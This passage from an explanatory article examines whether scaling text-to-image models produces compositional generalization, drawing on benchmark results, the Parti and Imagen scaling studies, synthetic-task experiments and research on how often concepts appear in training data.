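| Qwen-Image | 99.1% | 85.6% | 70.3% | 60.2% | 71.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 99.0% | 91.4% | 70.1% | 70.2% | 86.7% |

Getting a whole prompt right is much harder. The best result was 35.8%, from Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts. Without rewriting, Gemini got 58% of three-part prompts entirely right, but only 4% of ten-part prompts.

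Much of this collapse is what accumulated errors on individual parts would produce. Gemini got 84.4% of individual parts right. If its errors were independent, it would complete 0.844³ ≈ 60% of three-part prompts and 0.844⁶ ≈ 36% of six-part prompts. The raters' figures were 58% and 36%, so up to six parts there is little sign that combining parts causes additional errors. Gemini falls clearly below the prediction for prompts with more than six parts (the prediction for ten is 18%), but longer prompts may contain more counts and relations, which are harder. Each of the raters' figures comes from only about 50 images.

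Newer models already score close to the maximum on parts of this test too. In *CAST* (2026), scoring software gave FLUX.2-dev at least 0.95 out of 1 on 150 of the 800 prompts.

The hardest recent test, *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, October 2026), has 801 prompts meant to defeat the best models, such as a request for 23 dice whose faces add up to 131. The top image model, Google's Nano Banana Pro, met every requirement on 23.9% of the prompts, and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 did so on 14.9%. Nano Banana Pro did best on written text (41.5%) and on prompts with a hidden calculation (38.1%). It scored 27.8% on scenes that contradict common sense, 17.1% on exact quantities and 11.2% on spatial and 3D reasoning.

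Hu and colleagues chose the prompts for their difficulty, so these numbers don't mean that image models fail at most prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which people scored at 96.7% on GenEval, gets 5.5% on these prompts. Grading is also still a problem. On 117 of the harder questions, a vision-language model's answers matched people's 68.4% of the time when it only looked at the image, and 91.5% of the time when the software first marked the relevant objects with boxes and lines.

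Many of the failures occur because the image model doesn't work out what to draw. When the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts, GPT-Image-2.5's overall score rose from 14.9% to 33.0%, and its score on hidden calculations rose from 6.5% to 55.8%. The language model GPT-6 Astra, which draws by writing code, scored 40.5% overall, though its pictures were less attractive than Nano Banana Pro's. Rewriting did not help with spatial and 3D prompts, where GPT-Image-2.5's score fell from 18.4% to 12.5%.

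## Experiments on whether scale produces compositional generalization

GPT-4o succeeded where DALL·E 2 failed, but model size, training data, text encoders and much else changed between them, so it's unclear which change was responsible. A cleaner test would change one thing and hold the rest fixed. OpenAI published no such comparison for the armchair, but Google researchers made one the following year with a very similar model.

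### Parti and Imagen

Like DALL·E, Google's Parti turns an image into tokens and predicts them one after another. In *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained versions with 350 million, 750 million, 3 billion and 20 billion parameters on the same mixture of data. For every version, they used the same reranking model to select the best of 16 samples.

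On ordinary MS-COCO captions, the Fréchet Inception Distance improved from 14.10 for the smallest model to 10.71, 8.10 and 7.23 for successively larger ones. The last increase in size, almost sevenfold, improved the score by less than a point. To test harder prompts, the team wrote PartiPrompts, a set of over 1,600 ranging from "a rabbit" to a 67-word description of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. Five people compared each pair of images from the two largest models. The majority found the 20-billion-parameter model's image more realistic for 56.8% of the prompts and a better match for 62.7%, but they preferred the smaller model's match for more than a third.

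The larger model's gains in matching the prompt were greatest for written text, unusual perspectives and imaginary scenes. On the most basic prompts, its images were no more realistic. This roughly fits the scaling hypothesis, which predicts that size helps most when the prompt is unusual. But a preference for one image over another doesn't show that either was correct.

A second comparison, which bears more directly on novelty, set the largest Parti model against a retrieval system that returned the best match for each prompt from about 4 billion training images. People judged that Parti's image matched the prompt better only 55.2% of the time on MS-COCO captions, but 75.9% of the time on PartiPrompts. A model that reproduced whole training images would have been unlikely to win so often. The comparison did not include the smaller models, so it doesn't show that size made the difference.

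Even with 20 billion parameters, Parti usually placed objects left or right at random. It failed almost completely when a prompt gave separate counts for two kinds of object, and it drew bananas on a plate that was supposed to have none. It also had trouble putting a horse on top of an astronaut. Changing "riding" to "sitting on an astronaut's shoulders" sometimes worked, but most of those images still contained errors. Yu and colleagues note that WordsEye, a rule-based program from 2001, could handle counts, negation and positions precisely, although it was far less capable in other ways.

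Imagen, also from Google, is a diffusion model with a separate text encoder, a network that turns the prompt into lists of numbers for the image network to use. In *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) used T5, a language model trained only on text, as the encoder. They tried five sizes of T5, the largest with 4.6 billion parameters, and separately enlarged the image network from 300 million parameters to 2 billion. Both changes helped, but enlarging the text encoder improved the automatic scores for image quality and text match considerably more.

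Human raters compared images made with only two encoders, the largest T5 and CLIP's text encoder. The images were made from DrawBench, a set of 200 difficult prompts in 11 categories that includes "a horse riding an astronaut". In every category, raters thought the T5 images matched the prompts better, even though the two encoders had tied on the automatic scores for MS-COCO. The largest T5 is bigger than CLIP's encoder, but it also learned from different data with a different objective, so this result doesn't show whether size caused the improvement.

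The image network's size also seems to have mattered for these prompts. Versions with 300 million parameters did so badly on DrawBench that the team switched to 1 billion for the comparison. Giving the image network one vector for the whole prompt worked noticeably worse than giving it a vector for each token, which is consistent with Gwern's diagnosis of DALL·E 2.

### Held-out combinations of simple shapes

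Web datasets are too large and messy for anyone to know exactly which combinations a model has seen. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* by making their own training data. They cite the avocado chair as a case of a model combining learned concepts into something new, and ask why other combinations that look no harder fail. Stable Diffusion 2.1, for instance, could draw lizards in new colours but had trouble recolouring pandas, and changed the background or lighting instead.

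Each image contained one object of eight possible kinds: a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small. The training images covered only the large red circle and the three kinds that differ from it in one property. The model received three digits instead of a sentence, so a text encoder could not have caused its mistakes.

The diffusion model first learned to draw the four kinds of object in its training data. Around the 20th pass through the data, it could draw new kinds that differed from a training example in one property, such as a large blue triangle. Around the 40th pass, it suddenly became able to draw the small blue triangle, which differs from every training example in at least two properties. It had learned shapes and sizes early, but had failed at this combination because it kept drawing objects in red, the more common colour.

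A model's ability to combine the parts of a prompt can appear to improve abruptly because independent success rates multiply, as they did for the long prompts in GenEval 2. If a model gets each part right 50% of the time, it gets a two-part prompt fully right 25% of the time and a six-part prompt about 2% of the time. When its success rate on each part rises to 90%, those figures rise to 81% and 53%.

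However, Okawa and colleagues built this multiplication into their measure by training a classifier for each property and multiplying the three probabilities. When they scored the properties additively instead, progress looked smooth. The product is the fairer measure of whether a picture fits its prompt, since a small red triangle is wrong if the prompt asks for a blue one. Still, a sudden rise in the product doesn't mean the model has suddenly learned to combine properties.

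They also give a simple mathematical model. Suppose a combination requires *n* abilities, and the network has a chance *p* of acquiring each missing ability at every training step. After *t* steps, the chance that it has all of them is

P = (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ

If *p* is 10%, the network has a 90% chance of having learned a single ability after 22 steps, all three of a set after 32, and all ten of a set after 44. This is encouraging for advocates of scaling, because long combinations become possible soon after short ones. But the formula assumes that the network learns the parts independently, never forgets them, and can combine them without any extra learning. Fodor and Pylyshyn would dispute the last assumption.

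The ability depended on the choice of training images. When the only small objects in training were triangles, the model drew small triangles even if asked for small circles. Adding images of small circles afterwards didn't reliably fix this, and could worsen the model's performance on other combinations it had learned. A test on photographs of celebrities' faces reproduced the original pattern only partly, and Okawa and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to large models. Their main experiments varied the data and the length of training, not the size of the network.

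### When scaling works in synthetic tasks

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, varied both data and model size. Their main tasks are numerical. They start with a set of modules, each of which is a grid of numbers. To make a task, they choose a few modules, multiply each by a strength between 0.5 and 1, add them up, and use the sum as the first layer of a small network:

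f(x) = Ω · ReLU(Σ zₖΘₖx)

Here *x* is a list of 16 input numbers, Θₖ is a module and zₖ is its strength. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and Ω is an output layer that all the tasks share. A second network, the student, receives *x* and a description of the chosen modules, and must predict the output. The student is a standard multilayer perceptron, one of the simplest kinds of neural network, and has no part designed specifically to combine modules. In an image model, the modules would correspond to objects and a task to a scene that contains several of them.

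To scale the data, the researchers increased the number of modules from 8 to 32, combined more of them at a time, and varied the share of tasks they held out of training from 12.5% to 99%. The student did better on the held-out tasks as it trained on more distinct tasks. The number of training tasks it needed for near-perfect predictions grew more slowly than the total number of possible tasks. A network that had to learn every combination separately would not show this pattern.

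Making the student wider or deeper also helped if it had enough data. The extra capacity could instead have gone to memorizing the training tasks. With 16 modules and up to three in each task, the student accounted for at least 95% of the variation in the correct outputs on held-out tasks. This was true whether the description listed the modules, named them in a sentence, or just gave worked examples. Data and size had the same effects in a second set of tasks, where a network had to choose actions in a grid world to satisfy several preferences at once.

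They also proved that a network can approximate all of these tasks to within an error ε using on the order of 1/√ε + M neurons, where M is the number of modules. Going from 16 modules to 32 raises the number of possible trios of modules from 560 to 4,960, but it at most about doubles the number of neurons in this bound. For this class of tasks, the theorem supports Gwern's argument that a general procedure takes less space than a list of cases. It shows that a compact solution exists, but not that training will find it.

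Scaling produced compositional generalization only if the training tasks met two conditions. Every module had to appear somewhere in them, and the modules could not fall into separate groups that never mixed. The second condition would fail if avocados appeared only with other foods, armchairs appeared only with other furniture, and no example linked foods to furniture. The condition does not require avocados and armchairs to appear together, because a chain of other combinations could link them.

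Redhardt and colleagues prove that, without such links, different sets of modules can produce the same training data but give different outputs for the new combinations. No amount of data of the same kind, and no number of parameters, could then determine which set is right. In their experiments, breaking either condition hurt performance. Performance suffered when a few modules were very rare, but not when a few were very common.

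In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) varied the amount of data, the diversity of concepts and the coverage of combinations. They similarly found that diversity, rather than "mere data scale", drove generalization in vision models. If that holds for image generators, another million photographs of ordinary armchairs would help a model draw an avocado armchair less than a smaller number of photographs of unusually shaped chairs.

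The evidence that these results extend from synthetic tasks to models trained on web images is much weaker. Redhardt and colleagues tested four existing image models, including Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX.1-dev, on prompts such as a panda with melons for eyes wearing a Hawaiian shirt. The models did better on the types of prompt for which a simple classifier could identify the requested parts from the network's internal activity, the same relationship found in the student networks. But the researchers did not vary the image models' size or training data, and a difficult type of prompt could lower both the models' performance and the classifier's accuracy without one causing the other. The researchers also acknowledge that nobody knows the structure of real-world data well enough to say which training sets would provide the necessary coverage.

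### How often the training data contain each concept

Web data are not balanced. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts from 27 standard tests appeared in five collections of image-text pairs. They searched the captions for each concept, ran an image-tagging program over the pictures, and counted only the pairs in which both methods found the concept. More than two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare. The team compared the counts with the performance of 10 versions of CLIP and 24 text-to-image models, including DALL·E mini.

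Performance rose roughly in line with the logarithm of frequency:

performance ≈ a + b · log(frequency)

Each equal improvement therefore requires multiplying the number of examples by the same factor. If going from 1,000 examples to 10,000 adds five points, the next five points require 100,000. The relationship held when Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million images most similar to the tests from a training set of 200 million. On 290 rare concepts, such as the wormsnake, CLIP models scored up to 20 percentage points lower than on a standard test of object recognition, though the gap was smaller for the most capable models. For image generators, the main result uses a score for how attractive the pictures look, but the team found similar trends in human ratings and in how well the pictures matched their text.

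These findings are a good reason to distrust the phrase "zero-shot", which OpenAI used in the title of the DALL·E paper, because a model that has never trained on a particular test may still have trained on thousands of examples of the concepts in it. But the findings are not good evidence against the avocado armchair as a case of compositional generalization. Avocados and armchairs are both common, and the study counted concepts one at a time. Its curve is consistent both with a model that can combine any two common concepts and with one that needs examples of the specific pair.

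Several of the same researchers later tested combinations. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used images and captions whose objects had each appeared in CLIP's training data, but never all together. CLIP found the picture that went with a caption about as well for these new combinations as for familiar ones. It did slightly worse at finding the caption for a picture. This held for several model sizes and for training collections of 3 million to 400 million image-caption pairs.

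Wiedemer and colleagues found that the frequencies of separate objects predicted how well CLIP would do on the two together. They averaged the frequencies with the geometric mean, which for two objects is √(f₁f₂). An object with a million examples and one with a hundred have a geometric mean of only 10,000. One rare object therefore lowers the predicted performance on a pair, but neither avocados nor armchairs are rare.

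This is probably the best evidence from web data that a model can learn objects separately and recognize them in new combinations. But finding a picture is easier than drawing one. As the researchers note, a simple search engine could find all the pictures with the first object and then keep those that also contain the second, without accounting for how the two interact. They did not test variable binding with several objects, and suspect that it would be harder to predict. A model could do very well on their test and still give the hedgehog's hat and gloves the wrong colours.

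### Separating size, data and architecture

Parti provides the clearest evidence that larger models help, because its versions learned from the same data. The larger versions also used more computation on each example, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of parameters from that of computation. Size can't explain all of the progress since DALL·E either. The smallest Parti model had about one thirty-fourth of DALL·E's parameters but a better Fréchet Inception Distance on MS-COCO, at 14.10 against about 28 in Yu and colleagues' comparison. This score measures image quality rather than composition. Parti also had more data than DALL·E, a better image tokenizer and a technique called guidance, which pushes the output closer to the prompt.

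The controlled experiments suggest that variety in the training data matters more than volume. Better captions are another plausible cause of improvement. Udandarao and colleagues found that in 5% to 36% of image-caption pairs, depending on the collection, the caption and the image had none of the listed concepts in common. A model can hardly learn from such a pair which word goes with which object. OpenAI's paper on DALL·E 3 is titled *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, but DALL·E 3's advantage over DALL·E 2 on relational prompts can't show how much the captions contributed, since the two systems differ in other ways. Measuring that would require training one model twice on the same images, once with the old captions and once with the new ones.

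Architecture also matters. In early trials with up to 750 million parameters, Parti did better with a separate text encoder than with a single network like DALL·E's. In Redhardt and colleagues' synthetic tasks, transformers needed fewer distinct training tasks than multilayer perceptrons did. Gains from text encoders are harder to classify as effects of scale or architecture. Yu and colleagues found that training Parti's encoder on text beforehand made no significant difference to the images on average, but they kept training the encoder along with the image network, and it lost much of its language ability. Saharia and colleagues froze T5, so Imagen kept everything T5 had learned from about 800 gigabytes of text. Imagen's gain from a larger T5 therefore also comes from scale, but from scaling a network trained only on text.
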